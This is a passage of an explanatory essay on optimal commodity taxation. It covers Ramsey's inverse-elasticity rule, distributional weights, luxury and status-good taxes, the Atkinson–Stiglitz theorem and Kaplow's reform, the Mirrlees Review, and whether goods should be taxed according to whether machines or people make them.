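The inverse-elasticity version also assumes that firms can expand output at constant cost, while Ramsey's original result did not. In a passage quoted by the campaign group Prosper Australia, Ramsey set a small tax in proportion to the sum of the reciprocals of the demand and supply elasticities. A good in fixed supply, such as land, should therefore be taxed first, because the tax cannot reduce its supply.

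### Why necessities get the highest rates

People cannot easily buy less food or heating when prices rise, so necessities tend to have low price elasticities. *Commodity Taxation* includes low price elasticity in its definition of a necessity, but a good with a low income elasticity can still have a high price elasticity. For example, many buyers of the $2 supermarket loaf would switch to another brand if its price rose by 20 cents.

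The pattern holds better for broad categories such as food than for single products. Narrow categories also bring back the problem of the damsons, which *Value Added Tax and Excises*, by Crawford, Keen and Smith, illustrates with beer. A beer tax may have little effect on most other spending but a large effect on sales of wine and spirits, so the price elasticity of beer alone is a poor guide to the tax's effects.

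Stiglitz calls Ramsey's result "distinctly unpleasant". In the earlier example, Household A spends $16,000 on necessities and $4,000 on luxuries, and Household B spends $40,000 on necessities and $60,000 on luxuries. If these sums include tax at 25 percent of the final price on necessities and 6.25 percent on luxuries, A pays $4,250 in tax, or 21 percent of its spending, and B pays $13,750, or 14 percent.

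Few governments follow Ramsey's rule. According to *Indirect Taxes for Redistribution* (Boadway and Pestieau, 2011), almost all countries with a VAT favour some goods, often including food, children's clothing and heating. *An Inverse-Ramsey Tax Rule* (Micheletto, Moore and colleagues, 2025) suggests a reason besides fairness, which is that voters may overestimate how well they can avoid a tax compared with other people. Someone who expects to switch easily from restaurants to home cooking, while everyone else goes on paying, will prefer a tax on restaurant meals to a tax on bread. If voters are overconfident enough, they choose the opposite of Ramsey's ranking. The paper presents a model but does not test it, and concern for poor households seems the simpler explanation.

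### Counting who buys each good

*Optimal Taxation and Public Production* (Diamond and Mirrlees 1968, published 1971) extended Ramsey's problem to households that differ from one another, and *A many-person Ramsey tax rule* (Diamond 1975) developed the work further. The reasoning is the same as before, except that a dollar counts more for some households than for others.

Let *d* be the average social weight of a good's buyers, meaning the value that society places on an extra dollar for them, with heavier buyers counting for more in the average. Let *λ* be the value of an extra dollar of public money. When a higher tax costs buyers $1, society loses *d* and gains *λ*(1 − *τε*). At the best rates the loss equals the gain for every good. If the price of one good does not affect demand for the others, this gives

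*τ* = (1 − *d*/*λ*) / *ε*.

| | *d*/*λ*, necessity | *d*/*λ*, luxury | Tax on necessity (*ε* = 0.4) | Tax on luxury (*ε* = 1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every buyer's dollar counts equally | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 6.25% |
| Poorer buyers' dollars count for more | 0.95 | 0.6 | 12.5% | 25% |

The figures in the lower row can arise from households A and B. Suppose that, relative to a dollar of public money, a dollar for A is worth just over twice as much and a dollar for B is worth half as much. A buys 29 percent of the necessities but only 6 percent of the luxuries, so the average value of a dollar, weighted by purchases, is about 0.95 for necessities and 0.6 for luxuries. At the new rates, A pays 15 percent of its spending in tax and B pays 20 percent, so the tax is progressive.

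The average for necessities is only 0.95 because B buys most of them, even though they take a smaller share of its budget. Crawford and colleagues use the same fact to argue against low tax rates on food, since richer households spend more dollars on food and so save more from the low rate.

Accounting for who buys each good does not always reverse Ramsey's ranking. If *d*/*λ* is 0.95 for the necessity, the luxury gets the higher rate only if its own *d*/*λ* is below 0.8. If middle-income households also buy a lot of the luxury, its *d*/*λ* may be above 0.8, and the necessity would still bear the higher tax.

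### Estimates and value judgements

Economists can estimate price elasticities from how purchases respond to prices, and household surveys show who buys what. The social weights are value judgements. The value of public money is partly an empirical question and partly a value judgement, because it depends on how much revenue the state needs, how much good its spending does, and whom that spending helps.

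One common method sets a household's weight in proportion to its income raised to the power −*e*, where a larger *e* expresses more concern for equality. If *e* is 0, every dollar counts equally and the formula gives Ramsey's rates. If *e* is 2, a dollar counts 25 times as much for a household as for one with five times the income, and if *e* is 5, it counts 3,125 times as much.

The choice of *e* sometimes matters less than one would expect from these numbers. *Commodity Taxation* uses Irish data for 1987 to calculate the ratio of the revenue from a slightly higher tax to the harm to buyers, weighted in this way. With *e* at 2, the ratio was 2.26 for services, 1.63 for food and 0.42 for tobacco, and the order was similar with *e* at 5. Leaving aside the harm from smoking, Ireland should therefore have taxed services more and tobacco less. A similar calculation for India, with *e* at 2, produced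 a small subsidy for cereals but a tax of about 35 percent on edible oils, so even a strong concern for the poor does not mean leaving every food untaxed.

Gauthier and Henriet (2017), in *Commodity taxes and taste heterogeneity*, assume that French consumption taxes in 2010 and 2011 were optimal and work out which social weights, or how much each group's money matters, would make them so. Among poor households, the taxes appear to favour older, less educated people over younger working people in cities. The method can show which weights the taxes imply, but it cannot justify them because it assumes the taxes were optimal.

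The many-person rule also assumes that the state has no better way to redistribute. Atkinson and Stiglitz proved in 1976 that, under certain conditions, a well-designed income tax makes different rates on goods unnecessary. Boadway and Pestieau find in a simple model that if the income tax is less progressive than it should be, necessities should be taxed at lower rates than luxuries, although the reverse can hold if the poorest people cannot afford luxuries at all. *On the distributional effects of commodity taxation* (Carbonell-Nicolau, 2019) shows that taxing luxuries and subsidising necessities always reduces inequality if people's earnings stay the same, but may not if the taxes change how much people work.

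### Goods that people buy for their price or rank

Some luxuries may deserve a high rate even if nobody cares about inequality. *Diamonds Are a Government's Best Friend* (Ng, 1987) argued that taxes on certain goods leave their buyers no worse off. Suppose someone wants to give a $100,000 diamond, and both giver and recipient care only about what it cost. Without a tax, the money buys 10 carats. With a tax of half the final price, it buys 5 carats, both people are just as happy, and the state has $50,000. In the formula, *d* is zero because the higher price doesn't make buyers worse off, and *ε* is 1 because they always spend the same sum, so the best tax approaches 100 percent of the price. *Bling Bling Taxation and the Fiscal Virtues of Hip Hop* (Engström, 2010) concludes that the state should also heavily subsidise complements to such goods, presumably because the subsidy leads people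 to buy more of the taxed goods.

Kim (2022), in *Is luxury tax justifiable?*, doubts that people value luxury goods for their price. Suppose a US tax raises the price of a Porsche from $50,000 to $100,000. If Americans valued the car for its price, they would want it as much as an untaxed $100,000 Ferrari, and nobody would bother to import a tax-free Porsche from Europe. Kim expects that many people would. This is only a thought experiment, but it seems unlikely that many buyers would value a car more because they had paid tax on it.

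Buyers of a luxury car may want other people to know that they can afford it. Laurie Bagwell and Douglas Bernheim modelled this motive in *Veblen Effects in a Theory of Conspicuous Consumption* (1996). Under some conditions in their model, a luxury brand sells for more than it costs to make, even though it is no better than a cheap brand. Competitors do not bring the price down, because a cheaper version would not prove that its owner is rich. The extra price is profit, so a moderate tax can reduce that profit without changing what buyers pay.

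The economist Robert Frank worries more about the effect on everybody else. In Kim's summary of his argument, the merely rich copy the grander purchases of the very rich, and the standard rises for the people below, who save less, work longer or borrow to keep up. Each household's spending cancels out its neighbours', as in an arms race, so a tax that slows this spending could leave everyone better off. Bertrand and Morse, whom Kim cites, found that when rich people spend more, middle- and low-income people do too, especially on visible goods. Kim replies that these people may simply have seen something useful and bought a cheaper version. Frank would in any case tax each person's total spending at rising rates instead of drawing up a list of luxuries.

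### A robot that cleans and impresses

Most status symbols are also useful. Suppose a household robot costs $20,000, cleans well and impresses visitors. With a price elasticity of 1.6 and a *d*/*λ* of 0.6, the many-person rule sets the tax at 25 percent of the final price.

If half the value of the last dollar spent on the robot comes from the price itself, as Ng's argument implies, a higher price hurts buyers only half as much. The figure of 0.6 then falls to 0.3, and the best tax rate rises to about 44 percent. If Kim is right that nobody values the tax, the best rate stays at 25 percent.

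Frank's argument adds the harm to other people. If every dollar spent on robots makes others 10 cents worse off, and society gives those others the same weight as the buyers, the tax rises by 6 percentage points to 31 percent. In Bagwell and Bernheim's model, the size of the brand's markup matters more. If $5,000 of the price is pure markup, the state may be able to tax some of it away from the maker, but a tax of $8,000 would probably make cleaning more expensive too.

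Nobody can measure well how much of the robot's value comes from status. Kim points out that home automation saves people time, so a tax on the robot discourages people from using it to clean as well as to show off. The state could tax only a gold-plated version, but people who want to stand out would probably find another way.

Kim also argues that rich buyers pay for the early versions of products that later become ordinary, as they did with indoor toilets and personal computers. This is a good reason to hesitate before taxing a new kind of robot. It is a weaker reason not to tax luxury brands, since Carvalho and colleagues found that firms that sell mainly to the top 1 percent hold relatively few patents.

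### When the arguments apply to machine-made goods

The many-person formula does not depend on how firms make a good. Whether a good is made by machine or by hand, its tax rate should be high if its buyers are rich or cannot easily buy less of it. Automation affects the appropriate rate through supply. If any firm can copy a robot bakery at the same cost, only demand matters, as in the formula. If patents or a shortage of chips limit supply, owners earn rents. Stiglitz argues that the state should tax rents first and, where it cannot tax them directly, set higher rates on the products that generate them.

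Gao and Luo (2026), in *Fair Commodity Taxation*, study the extreme case of a monopoly with no production costs. The state in their model cannot tax income, so it charges a fixed tax per unit and shares the revenue equally among all potential customers. The earlier example of an AI assistant, which (100 − *p*) thousand people buy at a monthly price of *p* dollars, closely resembles this case. Without a tax, the company charges $50 and half of the 100,000 potential customers subscribe. With a tax of about $33 per subscription, it charges $67, a third subscribe, and everyone receives $11. The keenest subscribers are about $6 worse off, and people who would never have subscribed are $11 better off.

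Gao and Luo's theorem implies that a state that cares about equality among customers should choose a tax between $33 and $50 in this example. Within that range, a higher tax spreads the benefits more equally but reduces their total. However, the theorem leaves out the company's owners. At $33, customers as a group gain about $0.4 million a month and the company loses $1.4 million, because nearly 17,000 people give up a service that costs nothing to supply. The tax therefore makes sense only if society gives the owners' money much less weight than the customers'.

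The status argument applies to a machine-made good only if the good sets its owner apart, which is difficult when machines can make as many copies as people want. Imas and Mandel also found that being the only copy adds less value to an AI-generated print than to a human-made one. A company could still restrict the supply of a robot-made handbag to keep its price high, and automation would then widen the profit margin that a tax could take. Where companies do not restrict supply, a tax on status goods would fall mainly on handmade luxuries, which a tax on automated output would largely spare.

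## The argument for one rate on all goods

The many-person rule leaves out income taxes, which most states that tax goods also levy. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz included an income tax in the theorem they proved in *The Design of Tax Structure* (1976). If the theorem's conditions hold, the state should not tax luxuries more heavily than necessities, however much weight it gives to equality.

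### The Atkinson–Stiglitz theorem

The state in the theorem would like to tax people according to what they are able to earn, but it can observe only what they do earn. The theorem has four premises:

- People differ only in earning power, meaning what they can earn in an hour.
- Everyone's wellbeing has the form *u*(*v*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), *l*), where the *x*'s are quantities of goods, *l* is work, and *v*, the satisfaction a person gets from goods, is the same function for everyone.
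- The state observes earnings, can set any tax it likes at each level of earnings, and has chosen the schedule that best serves its aims.
- Nobody's purchases help or harm anyone else.

If all four hold, the best policy keeps the ratio between any two shop prices equal to the ratio between the goods' production costs. A 10 percent tax on everything meets this condition, and so does no tax at all. The state can offset a uniform tax by adjusting the income tax, so the theorem rules out different rates but doesn't settle whether to have a VAT. The theorem also depends on taxes on goods leaving relative wages unchanged, which is more doubtful when the tax depends on how firms make a good.

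The formula in the second premise combines two assumptions. The first is weak separability, which means that how much people work does not affect how they would divide a given budget among goods, and the second is that two people with the same budget would buy the same basket. Neither requires rich and poor people to buy the same things. As Boadway and Pestieau point out, goods can have very different income elasticities under weak separability, so the theorem applies to both luxuries and necessities.

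To see why the theorem holds, suppose a cashier earns $40,000 and a lawyer could earn $100,000. The state wants the lawyer to pay more, but the lawyer can escape the higher tax by working part-time and earning $40,000. This limits how progressive the income tax can be. A luxury tax would help if it fell on the part-time lawyer but not on the cashier. Under the theorem's premises, both would pay the same luxury tax, because people with the same income buy the same goods.

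Suppose the state taxes luxuries at 25 percent of their pre-tax price, and the price elasticity is 1.6, so people buy 40 percent less. The further loss in the table is the deadweight loss, calculated with the earlier formula.

| | Earns $40,000 | Earns $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Luxuries bought without the tax | $2,500 | $20,000 |
| Luxuries bought with the tax (price before tax) | $1,500 | $12,000 |
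| Luxury tax paid | $375 | $3,000 |
| Further loss from luxuries given up | $125 | $1,000 |
| Total harm to the buyer | $500 | $4,000 |

A lawyer who moves from part-time to full-time work loses an extra $3,500 to the luxury tax. An income tax of $500 on earnings of $40,000 and $4,000 on earnings of $100,000 would discourage full-time work exactly as much. But it would raise $4,500 from one person at each income, compared with $3,375 under the luxury tax, because it would not push either of them away from luxuries they want. The luxury tax therefore distorts what people buy as well as how much they work.

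### Kaplow's compensating reform

Atkinson and Stiglitz assumed that the state had already set the best possible income tax, which few people would say their own country has done. *On the Undesirability of Commodity Taxation* (Kaplow, 2004) showed that this part of the third premise is unnecessary. The proof constructs, step by step, a reform that starts from any income tax and any set of differentiated rates, moves to a single rate, and makes everybody better off.

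1. The state removes the differences between the rates, here by abolishing the luxury tax.
2. At each level of earnings, it changes the income tax until people who earn that amount are exactly as well off as before. In the example, the tax rises by $500 at $40,000 and by $4,000 at $100,000.
3. Nobody changes how much they work. Whatever hours a person considers, the satisfaction from the resulting budget is the same as before the reform, so the best choice is also the same. This step depends on weak separability.
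4. The state now has a surplus. Anyone who could still afford their old basket would use the new prices to choose a better one and end up better off, but the second step rules that out. The old basket must therefore be out of reach. Since earnings and production costs have not changed, each person must be paying more tax in total.
5. The state returns the surplus as an equal payment to everyone. With one person at each level of earnings, the surplus is $1,125 and each person receives about $560.

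People may work a little less once they have the extra money. That would shrink the payment but could not eliminate it.

Kaplow also proved that the state can make everyone better off by shrinking all the differences between rates in the same proportion. Changing one rate alone is less certain to help. If two goods are taxed at 10 percent and a third is untaxed, cutting one of the 10 percent rates to 8 percent narrows the gap with the untaxed good but opens a gap between the two taxed ones. Such a reform helps if people can reach their old level of wellbeing with baskets of goods that cost less to produce.

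People often defend luxury taxes on the grounds that the income tax is not progressive enough. Kaplow's result is a strong reply, because it shows that an income tax can achieve the same redistribution as a luxury tax with money left over. But the result depends on its premises, and economists have challenged each of them. Robert Frank's claim, discussed above, that luxury spending harms other people contradicts the fourth premise.

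### Goods that go with leisure

Suppose the part-time lawyer uses the free days to travel. At the same income of $40,000, the lawyer spends more on holidays than the cashier does, and weak separability fails. A tax on holidays falls more heavily on people who earn less than they could, so it encourages the lawyer to work full-time. People buy childcare in order to work, so a subsidy for it draws them into jobs. In 1953, more than twenty years before the theorem, W. J. Corlett and D. C. Hague derived the rule that goods which go with leisure should be taxed more heavily than goods which go with work.

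The objection is sound, but it gives little support to a tax on luxuries. Some leisure goods, such as television, are cheap, and some goods and services that help people work, such as a nanny's services, are expensive. Boadway and Pestieau cite research in which goods should be taxed more if consuming them takes time that people could have spent working. By that standard, a video game should be taxed at a higher rate than a $20,000 house-cleaning robot, even though the robot is the luxury and machines make both.

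The rule may even make taxes on goods regressive. Nishimura (2026), in *Supplementary Commodity Taxes, Labor Tax, and the Tax-mix*, studied a case in which spending on every good rises in proportion to a person's budget, so no good is a luxury or a necessity and only a good's link with work matters. The best taxes on goods then take a smaller share of disposable income from people who work more. If people with higher wages also work more, these taxes take a larger share from those with lower incomes, and the income tax has to do all the redistribution.

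In practice, governments would have difficulty knowing which rates to set. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a research institute in London, concluded in its review of the British tax system that it is "far from clear" how much variation in rates the effect on work would justify, or for which goods. A government might therefore make an exception for childcare, where the link with work is well established, and tax everything else at one rate.

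That compromise needs its own justification, because Kaplow's reform may fail when only some goods are separable from work, as Nishimura shows in a second paper, *Linear Commodity Tax Reform and Optimal Commodity Taxes under Partial Separability* (2026). Suppose the state evens out the rates on everything except childcare and adjusts the income tax so that the cashier is as well off as before. The part-time lawyer needs less childcare than the cashier, spends more on the other goods, and may gain more from the change. Some full-time lawyers may then prefer to cut their hours. One rate on the remaining goods is optimal only if their Engel curves meet a condition similar to linearity. Nishimura's result removes the guarantee that everyone gains from the reform, but it does not show that different rates would do much better.

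### People with different tastes

Two people with the same income and the same free time may still want different things. Saez (2002), in *The Desirability of Commodity Taxation under Non-Linear Income Taxation and Heterogeneous Tastes*, worked out when these differences justify taxing goods at different rates. Suppose a group of people had to cut their hours until they earned the same as a group who now earn slightly less. If they would still buy more of some good than the lower earners do, buying it is a sign of earning power that income doesn't capture, and adding a small tax on it is better than using the income tax alone. If they would buy less of it, the state should subsidise it.

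A good does not pass this test just because rich people buy most of it. Yachts would fail if lawyers who cut back to earning $40,000 bought no more of them than other people on that income, while opera tickets might pass if those lawyers kept buying them. Saez's own example is saving. Better-educated people save more than others with the same income, so high earners would probably still save more if they earned less, which is an argument for taxing interest. High earners also smoke less for reasons other than income, so the test would imply subsidizing cigarettes, leaving aside the harm to health.

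Tastes can also matter because they reflect needs. If two people have the same income but one has large medical bills, that person has less left for everything else, and the state may want to help them more. An income tax that depends on income alone cannot do this.

A defender of uniform rates can reply that the test is hard to apply. Household surveys show how purchases differ between income groups, but a government would need to know what high earners would buy if they worked and earned less. Saez did not see how to estimate the effect of the extra leisure on those purchases.

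Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, give a more exact account of when different tastes are harmless. Keeping weak separability, they prove that an income tax alone is enough if three conditions hold:

- A person's tastes do not affect how much an extra dollar is worth to them.
- The state does not care more about people with some tastes than about people with others.
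- Tastes are statistically independent of earning power.

If any of the three conditions fails, the state can generally do better by intervening in the market for some good. The first condition is especially hard to meet because someone who needs a lot of one good has less money for others, so an extra dollar is usually worth more to them.

Doligalski and colleagues use a simple model to find the best intervention. In the model, some people can work and others cannot earn anything. People vary in how much they want one good, and all of them need a minimum amount of everything else. Among those who cannot work, the people who most want the good run short of money. The best policy subsidises small purchases of it and taxes large ones. The subsidy reaches people who are short of money, and only people with earnings can afford the large, taxed purchases. A state could achieve the same result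 by giving everyone a basic amount of the good and taxing anything they buy beyond that.

Health care is a luxury in Hubmer's data, so a higher rate on luxuries would apply to it. The theorem assumes that people who buy a lot of health care are rich, but in practice they may be ill. The model of Doligalski and colleagues supports subsidising basic care.

A VAT is poorly suited to such a policy because a shop charges the same rate on a customer's first loaf as on the hundredth, and the state does not know who bought them. The model therefore supports public health care or food assistance better than it supports a zero rate on food.

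### Income that people can hide

The theorem assumes that the income tax applies to people's actual earnings. Suppose a consultant earns $100,000 but arranges to report only $60,000. The income tax misses the other $40,000, while a VAT collects something when the consultant spends it. *Tax avoidance and commodity tax differentiation* (Casamatta and Cremer, 2025) studies a model in which people can legally reduce their reported income, at a cost that rises faster the more they hide. In that model, taxes on goods become useful even if the theorem's other premises hold, and they remain useful when firms can hide some of their sales.

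This is a good argument for having a VAT, but a weaker one for giving it several rates. If only individuals avoid tax, a single rate is still best as long as Engel curves are straight lines. If firms avoid tax as well, a single rate is best only when spending on every good rises in proportion to the budget, so that there are no luxuries or necessities.

When Engel curves are not straight lines, luxuries should usually bear the higher rate. But a tax on luxuries discourages work most among the highly skilled, and the lost work could outweigh the gain in equality if such people make up most of the population. Casamatta and Cremer used estimates of Canadian spending between 1947 and 1979 to calculate the best rates for a more realistic population, assuming that only individuals avoid tax. The rates were about 18 percent on food, 19 percent on clothing, 22 percent on transport and 23 percent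 on recreation. Energy had the lowest rate, 15 percent, although it was a luxury in these data.

Nearly all of the benefit came from taxing consumption at all, and varying the rates between goods added almost nothing. Moving from no taxes on goods to the best set of rates produced a gain worth 0.6 percent of average labour income. The gain was also 0.6 percent in a version of the model with no luxuries or necessities, where every good was taxed at the same 20 percent rate. The reform's redistributive effects were much larger than its overall gain. The least productive people gained about 12 percent of their labour income and the most productive lost 9 percent.

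### An income tax that does not adjust

Kaplow's reform requires the state to change the income tax separately at every level of earnings. Boadway and Pestieau consider a state that can only tax all income at one rate and pay everyone the same amount. In their model, everybody buys the same amount of a necessity and spends the rest on a luxury.

If everyone buys $5,000 of food, cutting the tax on food by 10 percentage points gives each person $500, just as an equal payment would. The state pays for this by raising the tax on luxuries. Because richer people spend every extra dollar on luxuries, this works much like a higher rate on income. Together, the two changes act like a more progressive income tax, so in the model, low rates on necessities help when the income tax is not progressive enough and do harm when it is already too progressive. If the poorest people cannot afford luxuries, the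 result depends on whether people adjust their hours or only decide whether to work.

This result is compatible with Kaplow's because the two address different questions. Kaplow keeps the amount of redistribution fixed and looks for the most efficient way to achieve it. Boadway and Pestieau want more redistribution than the legislature has chosen and ask whether taxes on goods can provide it. The income tax is the better way to do this if the legislature would use it to raise taxes on the rich. If the legislature would refuse but would accept a low rate on food, the low rate may be the best policy available.

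The disagreement is therefore about politics. Kaplow suggests his reform may be politically plausible because it leaves the distribution unchanged. Boadway and Pestieau expect voters to notice a new tax on necessities more than the income tax relief that compensates them for it. If a legislature enacted only part of the reform, taxing food without compensating poor households, it could leave those households worse off.

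### A large subsidy for necessities

The theorem also assumes that people differ only in what they can earn, but some people have inherited money or saved more. Cremer, Pestieau and Rochet (2001), in *Direct versus indirect taxation*, proved that when people differ in wealth as well as earning ability, taxing goods at different rates remains useful even if preferences are separable. They did not estimate how far apart the rates should be in a real economy.

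Barczay (2025), in *On the Optimal Design of Consumption Taxes*, does so for the United States, and the rates differ widely. Households in the model differ in skill, wealth and luck. Their productivity rises and falls unpredictably, and they can protect themselves only by saving. They divide their spending among 11 categories of goods and services and an "outside good", which covers rent, mortgages, insurance and similar costs that American sales taxes do not reach. Barczay estimated the spending patterns from Consumer Expenditure Survey data on about 20,000 households from 2000 to 2019. For a household with the median income, four categories are necessities, including groceries, utilities and public transport. The other seven, including restaurants and recreation, are luxuries.

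The state in the model gives equal weight to each household's wellbeing and counts the years of transition as well as the final outcome. The average income tax rate adjusts to balance the budget. The best rates depend on what else the state can change.

| What the state can choose | Rate on necessities | Rate on luxuries |
|---|---|---|
| Current system, as modelled | 0% | 5% |
| One rate for all 11 categories | −26% | −26% |
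| Two rates | −40% | 0% |
| Two rates and the progressivity of the income tax | −52% | 7% |

Under the last policy, groceries that cost $100 to supply would sell for $48. A much higher and less progressive tax on labour income would pay for the subsidy. The economy would shrink by about 4 percent and the capital stock by 8 percent. Even so, Barczay estimates an average gain in wellbeing equivalent to 1.6 percent more consumption, and more than 60 percent of people would benefit.

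The model departs from the theorem mainly because households differ in wealth. They share the same tastes, and work does not affect how they divide their budgets, so neither of those premises explains the result. Barczay compares two households with the same labour income, one with almost no wealth and the other with a great deal. Of their spending on the 11 categories, the poorer household devotes 84 percent to necessities and the wealthier one 60 percent. Their purchases therefore reveal a difference that a tax on labour income misses, which the theorem rules out.

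Barczay describes two other benefits. Subsidised groceries act as insurance, since households spend a larger share of their budget on necessities when their earnings fall. The reform also shifts work towards the most productive people, who face a less progressive income tax and higher prices for the things they like to buy.

Some of the subsidy has little to do with the difference between luxuries and necessities. Even when the state must use a single rate for all 11 categories, it chooses a subsidy of 26 percent. Under the theorem, the income tax could achieve anything such a rate could. In the model, the single rate helps poorer households because they spend a larger share of their budgets on the 11 categories and a smaller share on the outside good. The model's income tax also follows a fixed formula, so the state cannot adjust it at each level of earnings as Kaplow's reform requires.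 Barczay does not separate these effects from the effect of wealth, so the gap of 59 percentage points between the two rates does not measure the effect of wealth alone.

The policy also does not tax wealthy people in the ordinary sense. With the baskets above, the household with little wealth would receive a net subsidy of a little over 40 cents per dollar of goods, and the wealthy household a little under 30 cents. The policy is harder on wealth than a uniform subsidy would be, but the clear losers are highly skilled, productive people, who pay the higher tax on labour income. Barczay also argues that a luxury tax can fall on existing fortunes without much distortion, because their owners have already saved the money and can avoid the tax only by not spending it. This works best if savers do not expect the tax, which a state can count on only once.

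The most direct objection to differentiated rates is that a state worried about unequal wealth should tax wealth or the income from it. Barczay's model keeps the tax on capital income fixed at 36 percent, so it does not test this alternative. The paper presents differentiated rates as most useful where taxing wealth is politically or administratively infeasible. But the model understates wealth inequality. The richest fifth of households own just over half of all wealth in the model and more than 80 percent in reality, so the advantage of taxing wealth through purchases may be larger than Barczay found. That advantage would also grow if wages became a smaller share of income, because a tax on earnings would then miss more of the difference between rich and poor.

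### What the Mirrlees Review recommended

The theorem influenced practical advice most through the Mirrlees Review, a study of the British tax system that the economist James Mirrlees chaired for the IFS. Its conclusions appeared in 2011. Britain was an obvious place to apply the theorem because it charged a zero rate of VAT on far more goods and services than most other countries, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Mirrlees Review of tax system recommends radical changes*.

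The Review recommended taxing goods at the same rate unless there was a strong reason not to. Adam's presentation of its findings, *Indirect and environmental taxation*, lists three exceptions: taxes on pollution, taxes on harmful goods such as tobacco, and favourable treatment of childcare. Helping poor households is not on the list. According to the IFS, the Review's chapter on VAT called the case for using reduced rates to help them weak, because Britain had better ways to redistribute.

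Boadway and Pestieau report that the Review drew on estimates of how British households' purchases vary with work, rather than simply assuming that the theorem's premises held. The necessities that the VAT favoured were mostly not linked to leisure, with childcare the notable exception. The Review set aside differences in tastes and needs and, like Kaplow, took the existing amount of redistribution as given.

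According to the IFS, a study for the Review estimated that abolishing zero and reduced rates would raise enough money to improve the living standards of poorer families and cut other taxes by £11 billion. It would also raise the retail prices index, a measure of the cost of living, by 3.5 percent. Shoppers would see the price rise in every supermarket, while the compensation would arrive separately through benefits and lower taxes. This is the political problem that Boadway and Pestieau describe.

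Most of the newer research is consistent with recommending a single rate for a country like Britain, which can raise benefits when it raises VAT. Casamatta and Cremer strengthen the case for taxing consumption but find almost no gain from varying the rates. Doligalski and colleagues give a good reason to provide some goods directly to people who need them, which a government can do while keeping a single rate of VAT.

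Barczay's result is the more serious challenge because it is based on a difference between people that is large in every rich country and that income tax doesn't account for. But it comes from one model of one country, where sales taxes leave out much of what households spend. To overturn the Review's advice, researchers would have to show that the best rates on necessities and luxuries still differ widely in a similar model where the state can raise taxes on capital and extend the consumption tax to the outside good.

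## Taxing goods according to how they are made

The arguments about luxuries and necessities compare different goods, such as yachts and bread. A tax on automated output could also treat two identical loaves differently, because machines baked one and people baked the other. Anyone who wants one loaf would be just as happy with the other, so any justification has to come from the tax's effects on production and wages rather than from differences between buyers.

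### Why economists usually leave production alone

Suppose a robot bakery can supply a loaf for $4.00 and a hand bakery can supply an identical one for $4.20. Without a tax, shops stock only the machine-made loaf. A 10 percent tax on machine-made loaves raises their price to $4.40, so shoppers buy the handmade ones. The state collects nothing, and each loaf uses 20 cents more labour and materials than it needs to.

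The state could instead charge 20 cents on every loaf, whether it is made by hand or by machine. The machine-made loaf then sells for $4.20, so shoppers pay no more than they did under the surcharge. Hand bakers lose out because bakeries need fewer of them, but the state can use some of the revenue to cut the tax on bakers' wages until their take-home pay recovers.

Diamond and Mirrlees proved a general version of this in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production*, which also extended Ramsey's rule to households that differ. Their theorem holds that a state should keep production efficient, so that the economy cannot make more of one good without making less of another, even if it has to use taxes that distort what people buy and how much they work. Households care about the prices they pay and the wages they take home, and a state with a separate tax on every good and every kind of work can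 set all of these, whatever firms do. If firms waste resources, the state can get them to produce more without changing those prices or wages, and give away the extra output. The proof also requires that firms make no pure profits or that the state can tax those profits away.

Taxes on business inputs break this rule, and they can compound. Suppose the state taxes every sale of machinery to a business at 10 percent and gives no credit for tax already paid. An oven maker buys a $6,000 robot arm, pays $600 of tax on it, and spends another $4,000 building it into an oven. The oven now costs $10,600, and the bakery that buys it pays 10 percent tax on that price, or $1,060. The bakery's total is $11,660 for an oven that would have cost $10,000 without the tax, an effective rate of 16.6 percent. A bakery that could get the same work done by hand for $11,000 will now do so, which wastes $1,000 and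 brings in no revenue from the oven.

### Helping displaced workers through the price of goods

In practice, states tax earnings from all occupations under one schedule, so a baker and a part-time engineer who each earn $40,000 pay the same. Naito (1999), in *Re-examination of uniform commodity taxes under a non-linear income tax system*, showed that under such a schedule, taxing goods at different rates can make everyone better off, contrary to the Atkinson–Stiglitz theorem, and that the state may also gain from distorting production.

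Suppose the state wants to take money from engineers and give it to bakers. Engineers can escape a higher income tax by cutting their hours until they earn what a baker earns. If the state taxes machine-made goods, shoppers switch to handmade ones. Firms then want more bakers and fewer of the engineers who run the robots, so bakers' wages rise relative to engineers'.

| | Before the tax | After the tax |
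|---|---|---|
| Baker's hourly wage | $20 | $21 |
| Engineer's hourly wage | $50 | $49 |
| Baker's earnings for 2,000 hours | $40,000 | $42,000 |
| Hours an engineer needs to earn the same | 800 | 857 |

Suppose the state raises the baker's income tax by $2,000, so the baker takes home the same as before. An engineer who wants the baker's take-home pay must now work 857 hours instead of 800. This makes cutting back less attractive, so the state can give bakers more before engineers reduce their hours.

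An income tax cut for people who earn $40,000 would not achieve this, because it would also reward engineers who work less to earn that amount. A higher wage for bakers does not reward those engineers, since an engineer who works part-time still earns an engineer's hourly wage. The tax on machine-made goods wastes some resources, but the waste grows with the square of the rate, while the benefit grows roughly in proportion to the rate. The benefit of a small enough tax therefore exceeds the waste.

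This argument depends on which workers the machines replace. If AI hurts highly paid workers most, as Wenger expects, a tax on its output would raise their already high wages and make redistribution harder. Naito's reasoning could then support a subsidy for some automated services.

### When people can change occupation

Saez argued in *Direct or Indirect Tax Instruments for Redistribution* (2002, published 2004) that Naito's case holds only in the short run, when people cannot change occupations and can adjust only their hours. In the long run, people choose an occupation based on its after-tax pay, and Saez treats hours within each occupation as fixed.

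Saez's example is a country where low-skilled workers make textiles and high-skilled workers make computers. A tariff on textiles works like a tax on buying textiles combined with a wage subsidy for textile workers. If hours are fixed, and a textile job pays $40,000 while a computer job pays $100,000, everyone who earns $40,000 works in textiles. Raising the textile wage by $1,000 then has the same effect on workers, and the same cost to the state, as cutting the income tax by $1,000 at that income. The tariff therefore adds nothing to what the income tax can do. Saez adds that this fits the politics of tariffs, since unions that represent today's blue-collar workers tend to favour them, while parties with a broader base tend to prefer income taxes or a VAT.

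The assumption of fixed hours matters. In *Differential Taxation and Occupational Choice*, Gomes, Lozachmeur and Pavan (2014) let people choose both their occupation and their hours, and gave each person a different level of skill in each of two sectors. The sectors' products are perfect substitutes, like the two loaves. The state still gains from taxing sales in the two sectors at different rates, even though this leads some people to work where they produce less. However, the best rates depend on how skills are distributed between the sectors, and the model gives no general reason to tax the more automated sector more heavily.

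### Taxing each kind of income separately

Jacquet and Lehmann (2025), in *Generalized Production Efficiency*, trace these disagreements to whether the state can adjust the tax on each kind of income independently. If it can, policies towards firms should aim only to raise output.

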